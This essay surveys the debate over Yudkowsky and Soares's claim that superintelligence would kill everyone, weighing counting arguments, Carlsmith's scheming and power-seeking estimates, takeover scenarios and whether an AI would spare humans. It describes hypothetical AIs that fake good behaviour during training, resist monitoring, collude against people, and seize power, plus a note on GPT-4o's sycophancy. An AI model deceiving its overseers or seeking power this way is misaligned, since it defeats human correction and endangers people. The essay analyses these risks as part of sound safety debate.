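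These cases are good evidence that training an AI to be friendly doesn't reliably make it friendly, but they are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against confidently applying lessons from chatbots to superintelligence, because a later kind of AI may have little in common with them. That warning should apply equally to chatbots' good and bad behaviour.

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that language models tuned to write flawed computer code also declared themselves Nazis and misbehaved in other ways. If bad behaviours occur together, good ones may too, so training an AI to act well in one respect might improve it in many. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this only slightly good news. They doubt that the AI's idea of goodness would still look good if a superintelligence pursued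 it to the limit, and they think an AI can have a concept of goodness without being motivated by it.

Harms was answering the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had reviewed the book and thinks engineers are better placed than the barn's owner. They know that the AI will meet new situations, so they can train it in many environments. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms agrees that this difference is important and gives some hope. But he doesn't see companies doing this, and he doubts that they could prepare an AI for technologies nobody has invented. His example is a digital copy of a person who has edited their own mind to want only accounting work, since practically nothing in a chatbot's training concerns how to treat such a being.

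Harms also argues that if people reward an AI for answers they like, it learns to tell them what they want to hear. He says this is how OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic. This argument doesn't depend on several goals fitting the same behaviour. The barn's owner fails to distinguish good goals from bad ones, but here the training favours a bad one. This seems a better reason to expect flaws in an AI's goals, because it starts from a known error in what people reward.

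Still, an AI can flatter people without wanting to kill anyone. Bentham's Bulldog argues that even a flawed AI would probably not be catastrophically flawed, because developers can punish any move towards harming people. Harms replies that AIs usually do worse at their tasks when they lose time or computing power, so training may teach them to want safety and power for their own sake, which could make a small flaw dangerous. Harms's argument is plausible, but neither writer has a way to measure how often this would happen.

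### Whether counting goals is evidence

Critics call this style of reasoning a counting argument. It holds that far more possible goals are bad than good, so training will probably produce a bad one. Carlsmith examined a version at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether advanced AIs might scheme, meaning perform well in training in order to gain power later. In that version, an AI that behaves well sincerely needs fairly specific goals, whereas a very wide variety of goals could give an AI a reason to scheme. Even so, Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at 25%, assuming that developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme. The book's argument doesn't depend on scheming, since an AI with bad goals could be deadly without having planned anything during training.

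Belrose and Pope (2024) think 25% is far too high. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they apply the same reasoning to a question whose answer is already known. A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, can overfit, which means it fits its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones. Functions that fit the training examples but fail on new ones vastly outnumber those that succeed on both, so a counting argument predicts that networks will nearly always overfit.

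Belrose and Pope consider a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. It trains on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Of all the functions that get those 992 right, the share that also gets more than half of new sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet networks trained this way do get new sums right. They also cite Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on others. Such networks are often close to ones that do well on both, but ordinary training does not produce them.

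Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes should get equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for dice because people make dice to be fair. Elsewhere the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, and dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives every event a 50% chance. They conclude that scheming is very unlikely to arise by itself, with a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less.

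The comparison with overfitting is a strong objection to treating all goals as equally likely, but it doesn't justify 0.1%, because refuting an argument for a high probability doesn't show that the probability is tiny. Belrose and Pope give some brief reasons to think training works against scheming. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it sees a chance to escape. They promised a fuller treatment in a later post.

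The best reply in the comments is that an AI that understands its situation, unlike a network that adds numbers, can know it is being tested. If it wants something badly enough, it has a reason to give the right answers whatever its goal is, because that is how it gets through training. Its success on new problems would then show that it is capable but reveal very little about what it wants. The commenter accepted that counting arguments provide negligible evidence if this kind of scheming isn't a realistic possibility. The reply also leaves open whether an AI might pick up decent goals before it is clever enough to deceive anyone, in which case it may have no reason to start.

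Several commenters said that careful people never meant to treat all goals equally. They would give more weight to simpler goals, or to whatever goals training tends to find, and they believe that most of the weight would still fall on goals that are bad for people. But then the number of bad goals matters much less than the weights. One sceptic gave the example of a biased coin that comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Nearly all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, yet we can be confident that its chance of heads is close to 60%.

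The same sceptic brought up an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the AI learned to run right and ignore the coin, which is a simple example of the red barn problem. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. The AI learned the intended rule even though a vast number of strange rules would also have fitted those mixed episodes. The result suggests that a little well-chosen training can rule out many wrong goals, though an AI playing a simple game is very different from a superintelligence.

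*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) objects that the chance of a "random" AI having friendly goals is undefined until someone describes how the AI is chosen. It compares this to Bertrand's paradox, an old puzzle about an equilateral triangle drawn inside a circle with its corners touching the edge. The puzzle is how likely a random straight line between two points on the circle is to be longer than a side of the triangle. The answer depends on how the line is chosen. If someone picks the two endpoints at random, it is 1/3. If they pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, it is 1/2. If they pick the line's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle, it is 1/4.

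A commenter objected that friendly AIs would be extremely rare under almost any way of choosing AIs, unless someone deliberately built in a lot of specific information. The writer replied that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet evolution makes legs quite easily, and nobody really knows how hard it is to set up a training process that just as easily produces AIs that don't kill people.

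By the end of the exchange, the two were closer than they had seemed. The writer accepted that counting provides some evidence, though weaker evidence the less it resembles how engineers really train AI. The commenter made up some figures on the spot as an illustration. A superintelligence chosen at random would have an absurdly small chance of being friendly. Starting from a model trained on human data would raise the chance to around 20%, and further training might raise it to 50%. Someone can therefore agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that very few possible superintelligences would be friendly and still put the chance of getting one at 50%, because that chance depends almost entirely on how well training selects for friendliness.

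### Goals that leave no room for people

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if training fails and an AI ends up with a goal nobody intended, keeping humans would almost never be the most efficient way to achieve it. They are responding to the hope that such an AI would still find humans interesting or useful. Their example is an AI that loves symmetry. People are fairly symmetrical, and they make symmetrical things such as car wheels, but the AI could rearrange the atoms in people into something more symmetrical, or replace human industry with better factories. Even if it specifically liked human symmetry, it could clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies using few resources, much as farmers have done with chickens to get eggs.

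This is convincing if the AI doesn't care about people at all. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI would have to care about people at least a little to keep them alive and well. Their own barn example implies that training will produce a large mixture of preferences, and an AI that learned from human writing and approval might easily pick up one that concerns people. They would answer that such a preference would probably be distorted, and that people might not enjoy what the AI did about it. Whether a little concern would be enough to make a victorious AI spare people is a separate dispute.

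### Getting its way

Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans at war with a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. In Kraus's summary of their reasons, a machine could think thousands of times faster than a person because computer chips switch far faster than neurons fire. It could also hold more in memory, copy itself in minutes and find strategies that no human can foresee. The book illustrates the argument with a long story in which an AI called Sable takes over the world.

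Kraus doubts that such an AI would find it as easy as Sable does. Better security at AI companies and biological laboratories would remove some of its options, and cheap language models could monitor its messages and memory for signs of a plot. By the time a full superintelligence exists, there might also be billions of other capable AIs that don't want it to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans wouldn't know how to steer those AIs either, so the AIs could make a deal with each other that leaves people out. This reply depends on the claim that training gives people very little control. If training works fairly well, some of the other AIs might be on humanity's side.

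A commenter at the newsletter Understanding AI thinks that Yudkowsky exaggerates what intelligence can do by itself, and cites his 2008 claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. The thesis doesn't depend on that claim, since an AI could defeat humanity without being able to infer so much from so little evidence. But inventing new weapons may require slow experiments, and an AI only moderately smarter than people might not have long before people noticed what it was doing.

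The argument is stronger for an AI far beyond human ability than for the first one that tries to take over. Shlegeris writes in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that before superintelligence arrives, the world will already have much more powerful AI than today's, and researchers will be more used to seeing their AIs do harmful things nobody intended. He thinks the book says almost nothing about this and considers that a big hole in its argument. Clara Collier, another critic, similarly says in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book's scenario makes sense only if there is a pretty radical jump from earlier systems to the first dangerous one. The case therefore depends more on the speed of AI progress than the book suggests.

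### How many things have to go right

In a more practical version of the narrow-target argument, people survive only if they solve several problems at once. Harms points out that someone has to find a way to align AI in time, and that developers have to use it in every AI that matters. If the method makes an AI slower or less capable, companies racing each other may leave it out. Partial success may not help much either, just as understanding 90% of a proof doesn't mean the theorem is probably true, and checking 90% of a bank's software doesn't mean the money is probably safe.

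Suppose that survival needs five things to go right, and that each has a 60% chance. These numbers are only illustrative. If the five are independent, the chance that they all go right is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.08, or 8%.

Somebody could therefore be mildly optimistic about each problem and still put the probability of extinction at 92%. On this view, uncertainty about whether each of the five problems will be solved is a reason to doubt that all of them will be. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares can be so confident about the outcome without being confident about how things will go wrong.

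The result depends heavily on independence. Suppose instead that alignment is either a fairly easy problem or a very hard one, with even odds. In the easy case each requirement has a 90% chance, and in the hard case it has a 30% chance. Each still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance of survival is now

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.30, or 30%.

If the five always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 60%. Some correlation seems likely, because a cautious government or a discovery that let researchers read an AI's goals would help with most of the problems.

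The chance of survival is also higher if one safeguard is enough by itself. Suppose there is a 30% chance that ordinary training gives AIs a firm refusal to kill people, and that this refusal would save humanity even if everything else failed. With five independent requirements, the chance of survival rises from 8% to 1 − (0.92 × 0.70), or about 35%.

| Assumption | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
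| Five independent requirements | about 8% |
| Five partly correlated requirements | about 30% |
| Five requirements that succeed or fail together | 60% |
| Five independent requirements, plus a 30% safeguard | about 35% |
| Five partly correlated requirements, plus a 30% safeguard | about 51% |

Adding more requirements can't push the chance of extinction above 70% while that safeguard has a 30% chance of working. To be nearly certain of extinction, someone has to be nearly certain that no such safeguard exists and that the problem isn't one of the easy ones. The philosopher William MacAskill makes a related point when he asks why all of today's safety work must fall short. Critics of the book often split the path to extinction into many steps, and the same arithmetic can then make extinction look unlikely.

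### A case with spare arguments

Kendiukhov (2025), in *The statement "IABIED" is true even if the book IABIED is mostly false*, argues that the thesis would stand even if more than 95% of the book's specific arguments were wrong. His reason is that people have to solve many diverse, hard and independent problems at once, under severe time pressure.

This can be good reasoning. If there are twenty separate ways for a superintelligence to kill everyone, and each has only a 10% chance of being real and unavoidable, the chance that at least one is real and unavoidable is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Disproving half of them would still leave a 65% chance from the other ten.

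But it only works if each argument can establish the conclusion on its own, and if they don't all depend on the same assumption. The claims that people can't control an AI's goals, that most goals are deadly and that the AI would win must all hold for the case to succeed, so a critic who refutes one has done serious damage. Many of the reasons for expecting alignment to fail also share an assumption, that methods which work on weak AIs will stop working on AIs strong enough to kill everyone. If that assumption had a 70% chance of being true, arguments that relied on it couldn't justify confidence above 70%, however many there were. Kendiukhov asserts that the problems are independent but doesn't show it.

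### Which steps could support near-certainty

The claim that a superintelligence would get its way may well support near-certainty, mainly because of how Yudkowsky and Soares define superintelligence. If an AI can plan, invent and persuade better than all of humanity, and people have nothing comparable on their side, it is hard to see how they would win. The claim that an AI with no concern for people wouldn't keep them alive and well is also strong, because it follows from fairly simple reasoning about efficiency.

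The claim that today's methods can't give an AI acceptable goals is much more a matter of judgement. The red barn example shows that training could go wrong, and misbehaving chatbots show that it sometimes does, but neither shows how often it would go wrong in a superintelligence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical essay, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that anyone could test against data. Their years of failed attempts to solve the problem are a real reason for pessimism, but it is harder to say whether they justify 75% confidence or 99%.

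Most of the disagreement over the book's confidence concerns this claim. To be 95% sure of all three claims, someone needs to be about 98% sure of each, given that the others are true. Someone who is 98% sure about the AI's indifference and its victory, but only 75% sure that training will fail, would be about 72% sure of all three.

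## Whether an AI takeover would kill everyone

The book's title is true only if an AI takeover would kill every human being. Some researchers who consider takeover a serious danger reject the claim that it would kill everyone.

### What an indifferent AI would do

Soares argued that a takeover would kill everyone in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), an essay about an AI that doesn't care about people. Such an AI would still want energy and materials. Plants and animals, including people, contain energy that it could use to work faster. The Sun holds far more, but Soares thinks the AI would harvest living things too, as long as they yielded more energy than it used to collect them. If it also surrounded the Sun with collectors, or took the Sun apart, the Earth would freeze.

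Soares also thinks the AI would have a reason to kill people deliberately, because humans who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He expects killing people to be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. One commenter disagreed, arguing that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person and still use less than a trillionth of its resources.

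People haven't wiped out horses, but Soares doesn't find this reassuring. Their number fell sharply after cars replaced them, and those that remain are alive because some people like having them around. An AI would need to like having people around in the same way.

Greenblatt agrees that an AI with all the power and no motive to keep anyone alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of its industry, which might boil the oceans. The two sides disagree mainly about whether an AI that took over would have such a motive.

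### Outcomes with survivors

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss outcomes in which some people survive in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* They say they do so to show why these outcomes are unlikely and why most of them would still be catastrophic. In their poison comparison, even the miracle cure leaves the patient paralysed. They compare arguing over ever more unusual exceptions to playing philosophical games on the deck of the Titanic.

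Soares made the same point in a 2025 reply to Greenblatt on X. He wrote that they agree on what matters most, that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and at best leave people as something like zoo animals. Greenblatt does agree that most of the future's value would be lost. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives a more optimistic view of the survivors' lives, arguing that a superintelligence that decided to keep humanity could look after people as well as the resources it allotted to them allowed, though they still wouldn't control their own future.

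All this supports the book's case against building superintelligence, but not the claim in its title that everyone would die. That claim would be false if an AI kept a few thousand people in captivity.

### The price of sparing people

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments on Soares's essay that Soares should have asked how much an AI would gain by killing people. He guessed that the gain would be between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources.

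An AI that spared people would lose resources mostly through delay. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, so an AI that starts spreading later will reach fewer of them. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive, perhaps in shelters while industry wrecked the planet around them, would delay an AI by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. He thinks an AI would give up more by preserving the Earth, but probably still less than a billionth of what it could eventually obtain. It might give up a trillionth by keeping people only as uploads, digital copies of their brains running on computers.

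Sparing humanity would take so small a share of an AI's resources that even a very weak preference for doing so could save everyone. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy, like people's, and knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would make him confident it wouldn't care at all about the civilisation that created it.

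In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky answers a similar argument. To let the Earth keep its sunlight, an AI would have to give up about 0.000000045% of the Sun's output. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and Arnault won't send you $77.18 just because he can afford it. This reply works against people who think a superintelligence will leave the Earth alone simply because space is big. It works less well against Christiano, who is talking about an AI with some wish to spare people, because Arnault would presumably pay $77 to save a village.

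### What slight caring would have to mean

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes made a better objection to the argument that sparing humans would take few of an AI's resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents will spend their whole fruit budget on peaches rather than put 1% of it toward apples. In the same way, an AI might slightly prefer a world with humans in it but value an extra galaxy much more. Even a billionth of the reachable universe could be very useful to the AI if it amounts to a whole galaxy.

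A reader of Redwood Research's copy of the notes suggested some figures to illustrate this. Suppose an AI loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units for each star it can use as it likes. It would lose eight billion units by killing eight billion people, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing them. Our solar system has only one star, but a galaxy like ours has about a hundred billion. If sparing people meant giving up one such galaxy, the AI would kill them, even though it cared about every one of them.

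Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of caring, in which an agent sets aside a small share of whatever it has, however much that is. He doesn't think people would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain another galaxy, and he considers such respect for existing beings fairly natural. The commenter thought this described humans well but was a poor fit for AIs trained by trial and error. Neither could point to evidence about superintelligences, though whether anyone survives depends heavily on whether they would care in this way.

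Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would care about people even slightly, a doubt they list among their central points in *Resources for Chapter 5*. In another supplement page, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they admit that humans pick up all sorts of odd concerns. The book has a parable about aliens who care how many stones are in their nests, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that at least one human will now bring forty-one stones into the house to prove a point. But they mostly doubt that AIs would adopt preferences so freely from the concepts in their training data.

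Soares also expects any weak preference an AI has about humans to become distorted. He told Christiano in 2023 that an AI was moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he expected it to build an improved imitation of humanity, much as people who set out to preserve nature might decide to remove the suffering from it.

This is a serious worry, because an AI could, for example, like human conversation and get more of it from machines. It applies less to an AI that cares about what existing people want for themselves, since replacing them with imitations wouldn't give them what they want. Greenblatt thinks AIs are reasonably likely to acquire some preference of this kind even if companies put no more effort into alignment than is good for business. His main example is humans, who have such a preference, but his critics say he is generalising from a single case.

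### Selling humanity to someone else

An AI that didn't care about people might keep them alive to trade to someone else. For instance, it could store or shelter them in case it later met aliens who wanted them.

Greenblatt and Christiano also take seriously a stranger idea called acausal trade, in which parties that can't communicate each predict what the other would do and act as though they had made a deal. Christiano suggests that humans who kept control of their future could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that had really won couldn't rule out being in such a simulation, so it would have some reason to be kind.

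Soares is sceptical of the high probability Greenblatt gives to trade, because trade seems to him a narrow outcome. He would also count most versions of it as death.

Another commenter on the notes pointed out that some buyers might pay for free and flourishing humans, but others might want a frozen specimen or an entertaining zoo. A stored scan would suit many of them, and the AI could make one before it knew which buyers existed. Greenblatt answered that he would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something people consider as bad as death. He also thinks that keeping people physically alive would take few more resources than scanning them, because the AI has to round them up either way.

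In a later comment, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would care enough by itself at about 35%, and the chance that trade would give it enough incentive at about 75%. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − (0.65 × 0.25) ≈ 0.84, or 84%.

That is probably too high, even on his own view. The 75% applies only if the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody outbids the humans' friends. He also agrees that the two probabilities are correlated, since both depend on how common kindness is among intelligent beings. The reader who supplied the figures about stars could not put the chance that an AI would have any of these motives above 10–15%.

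### Deaths during the takeover

An AI with a slight preference for keeping people alive would still kill them if it had to in order to win. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is a conflict between powerful AIs. An AI that spared people could fall a few days behind its rivals, and in a war it might lose a large share of everything as a result. He also thinks that weak AIs might kill a lot of people while taking over, either to carry out threats or because they had no other way to make sure humans were harmless.

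A commenter on Greenblatt's notes considered this by far the most plausible route to extinction. The commenter argued that an AI only a little smarter than humanity would be vulnerable to missile strikes, sabotage or a competing AI, and that a manufactured virus would remove most of those threats at once. Greenblatt replied that human coups are surprisingly bloodless. Other commenters objected that people who stage coups want a population to rule, while an AI wouldn't need one.

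The objection seems right, but an AI that takes over by killing people doesn't have to kill all of them. Once the survivors are too few and scattered to threaten it, the small amount of resources needed to spare them becomes relevant again. Greenblatt asks whether killing 90% of people would help a takeover much more than killing 30%, and killing the last 1% would presumably help even less.

### Greenblatt's estimates

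Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, extinction would be about 25% likely and about half of all living people would die on average. He calls the notes containing these estimates low-effort and very speculative.

| Cause | Many people die | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | about 25% | about 15% |
| An active wish to kill or alter people | about 8% | about 4% |
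| The takeover itself | about 25% of people on average | about 5% |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion hasn't already killed everyone. For industrial expansion, Greenblatt starts with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive. He then gives a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, because the AI is impatient, is racing other AIs or never acts on such a minor priority. This leaves about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He raises that slightly because the AI might care a lot about keeping people alive, or might not want rapid expansion.

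Greenblatt defines death broadly. He counts people as dead if they are rewired against their will into someone very different, or if they are uploaded and would not accept this on reflection. He says his numbers would change little if he counted all uploads without informed consent as death.

His estimates have changed over time. In 2023 he put the chance of extinction given takeover at about a third, and he later lowered his figures, giving even the death of more than 99% of people only a 20% chance. In September 2025, in the comments on *The title is reasonable*, he suggested 30% for extinction. After publishing the notes he became a little more pessimistic and raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people to about 35%. These are rough guesses, but all of them are far below near-certainty.

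Others have read the same arguments and reached conclusions much closer to those of Yudkowsky and Soares. One person responding to the notes estimated that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average, partly because a misaligned AI might behave erratically and not calculate how many galaxies it would lose by sparing humans. Raemon defends the book's title but agrees that people can fairly reject its literal meaning on the grounds that an AI might be slightly nice and sparing humans would take very little of its resources.

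Soares's position in 2023 was more guarded than the book's title. He told Christiano that he wasn't arguing with high confidence against humanity getting "a small future on a spare asteroid-turned-computer or an alien zoo", and that he hadn't thought much about which of these was likely. He cared more about losing the rest of the universe. A commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed, and compared Soares to climate activists who falsely claim that missing an emissions target will kill everyone. Soares denied misleading anyone, because he saw no plausible future for humanity that didn't pass through something he would call death.

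### How far apart the outcomes can be

In 2023, Christiano published separate estimates for several outcomes, and he doesn't appear to have revised them since. He gave a 22% chance of AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years. He warned that his answers change from day to day and that readers should treat the numbers as having half a significant figure.

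The 20% consists of an 11% chance that most people die because of a takeover and a 9% chance that they die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war. He put the chance of a takeover at 22%, so he expected only about half of takeovers to kill most people within the decade. By "most" he meant more than half, so his figure for extinction would be lower. The 46% is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for other deaths and 15% for other damage, such as a permanent dystopia. Most people would therefore still be alive ten years later in more than half of the futures he counted as ruined.

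None of these is an estimate of the book's thesis, because they aren't conditional on superintelligence being built and they allow for efforts to prevent disaster. When a commenter asked about a world that made no effort to avoid takeover, Christiano raised his estimate of takeover to around 50%.

As an illustration, suppose someone thinks that building superintelligence with today's methods would lead to a takeover 90% of the time, and that half of all takeovers would kill everyone. Their probability of extinction by that route is

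0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45, or 45%.

With Greenblatt's 25% instead of the 50%, it would be 22.5%. Either person could support a worldwide ban on superintelligence and still think the book's title is probably false. To be 95% sure that everyone dies, even someone certain of a takeover would have to believe that at least 95% of takeovers leave no survivors.

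## Estimates made by multiplying the steps

Many people who estimate the risk of catastrophe from AI describe a series of steps that would lead to it. They give each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and then multiply the probabilities. These estimates go wrong when people choose bad probabilities or leave out other ways the same catastrophe could happen.

Two published estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of the steps came to about 5% and 2.6%, far below near-certainty. Soares assigned his own probabilities to the steps of the 5% estimate and got 69%.

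### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

He considered AI that can make and carry out plans, understands what it would gain from power over people, and beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These requirements are weaker than the book's for superintelligence, which has to be better than people at almost everything.

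Carlsmith put the chance that such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 at 65%. Given that, he thought it 80% likely that there would be strong incentives to build them, because he expected planning and strategic understanding to be necessary or very helpful for many tasks. The other 20% was mainly for the possibility that narrower systems could do the same work. He gave only 40% to his third premise, that it would be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive enough to use. He argued that an AI would need a fairly particular set of motives to fake good behaviour, and that people would be watching for it.

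If all that happened, he gave a 65% chance that the systems would seek power in ways that caused more than a trillion dollars of damage, and a 40% chance that this would grow until nearly all of humanity had permanently lost power. He was 95% sure that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe. The total is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives only the new total, so it doesn't show which premises he changed his mind about.

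Both figures include the chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070, and both count catastrophes that leave people alive, so neither estimates the book's thesis. Assuming that such systems can be built by then raises the 5% to about 8%, and Carlsmith says his numbers would be higher if he assumed sufficiently advanced systems.

He also warns readers not to rely on the product. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He considers the product a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, scientists might build a power-seeking AI out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for cases like that. An estimate this unstable is weak evidence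 against someone who says 95%, although even Carlsmith's high values give only about 40%.

### Soares fills in the same steps

Before he and Yudkowsky wrote their book, Soares reviewed the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which includes Carlsmith's replies. Soares praised the report as clear and well reasoned but thought 5% was much too low. He then gave his own probabilities, estimated off the cuff and to the nearest 5%.

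| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure ÷ Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such AI is possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 40% | 90% | 2.25 |
| It seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 1.5 |
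| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% | 2.4 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 1.05 |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 69%** | **about 13** |

Two of the six estimates account for most of the thirteenfold gap between Carlsmith's total and Soares's. Carlsmith's total would have been 27% if he had used Soares's figures for the difficulty of building safe AI and for the step from serious damage to a complete loss of power, and kept his own figures for the other four.

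Soares thinks AI could kill everyone even if alignment isn't extraordinarily difficult. Alignment only has to be too hard to finish in the time between one team building a sufficiently capable AI and somebody deploying one. He expects that period to be chaotic. If an AI drew up plans to kill everyone, he imagines its developers would retrain it until it stopped showing them such plans, while a few worried employees protested. He compares saying "maybe it won't be very hard to align these things" to saying "maybe my code won't have bugs".

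Carlsmith expects developers to spend years working with AIs capable enough to teach them something about the real problem. They would try these systems in limited settings, see what went wrong and reduce the systems' powers if necessary. He thinks the image of a big red button that developers press once while crossing their fingers is misleading. This is the same dispute about whether lessons from weaker AIs carry over to the first ones that could take control, and the two men's figures of 40% and 90% largely depend on it.

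Their other large difference is over what would happen after an AI caused a disaster. Soares thinks few AIs could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, and that progress might take AI past that range in a weekend. He also expects people to waste any warning they get. He writes that COVID-19 was a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and he would bet that governments still won't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though only a handful of academics would fight a ban.

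Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling, but pointed out that much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had a large effect on nuclear power. If an AI killed 50 million people with a biological weapon and governments had to switch off the internet to stop it, he would expect research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares agreed that this might change minds, but doubted that an AI would be both dangerous enough to do so much harm and weak enough to lose.

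Carlsmith said he had been thinking about revising his 40% for this premise, because scenarios in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may overlap more than he had assumed with those in which it takes over completely.

Readers of the exchange disagreed about which step mattered most. One saw plenty of worrying signs that training would give powerful AIs bad goals, but no "slam dunk argument" that it would, and thought this should rule out strong confidence in disaster. Another said the optimists' real mistake was expecting too much of global coordination.

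Without the first premise, Soares's figures multiply to about 81%. This is closer to the book's question, though it still includes outcomes in which some people survive. He thought his numbers were too low. He also said he would give humanity much better odds if AI of this kind arrived after 2070, which is consistent with the book limiting its claim to AI built with present methods and understanding.

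### Bentham's Bulldog and the 2.6%

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reached a much lower estimate in his 2025 review of the book. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the reply by Harms, lists the steps. Each is a way for humanity to avoid catastrophe, and its probability assumes that the earlier ones have failed.

| Way of avoiding catastrophe | Chance it works | Chance it fails |
|---|---|---|
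| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods fix the problem | 70% | 30% |
| People notice a near miss and shut the AI down | 60% | 40% |
| Superintelligence can't defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

Catastrophe requires all five to fail:

0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 ≈ 0.026, or 2.6%.

Bentham's Bulldog still thinks you are much more likely to die from a misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident, and he encourages readers to get jobs in AI alignment. His 2.6% estimate covers disempowerment as well as extinction. It excludes the chance that people use AI to cause such a catastrophe, which he separately puts at 8%.

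The 2.6% can't be compared directly with the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, because several of the steps describe ways in which the book's conditions would not be met. The thesis doesn't apply if nobody builds superintelligence. It also doesn't apply if people shut down a dangerous AI and ban its successors until they have solved alignment, because nobody would then have built superintelligence with today's methods. It may not apply to a superintelligence built with better alignment methods either, depending on how much better they are.

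If we leave out those three steps and keep his other two figures as they are, we get

0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24, or 24%.

Bentham's Bulldog doesn't offer this number, and someone who thinks the thesis covers the improved methods would put it at about 7%. But his beliefs seem to imply a probability between 7% and 24% for the book's question, which is three to nine times his headline figure of 2.6%. He still disagrees strongly with Yudkowsky and Soares, but by less than the gap between 2.6% and 95% suggests.

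### What near-certainty would take

Bentham's Bulldog also argues more generally against near-certainty. Someone who thought each of his five safeguards was 90% likely to fail would put the chance of catastrophe at only 59%, and at 80% each, about one in three.

| Chance of each step | Three steps | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
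| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 98% | 94% | 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

Someone who is 90% sure of a catastrophe that takes five steps must give the steps an average probability of about 98%, and someone who is 95% sure must give them about 99%. Few people are comfortable being that confident about anything to do with an AI that doesn't exist yet.

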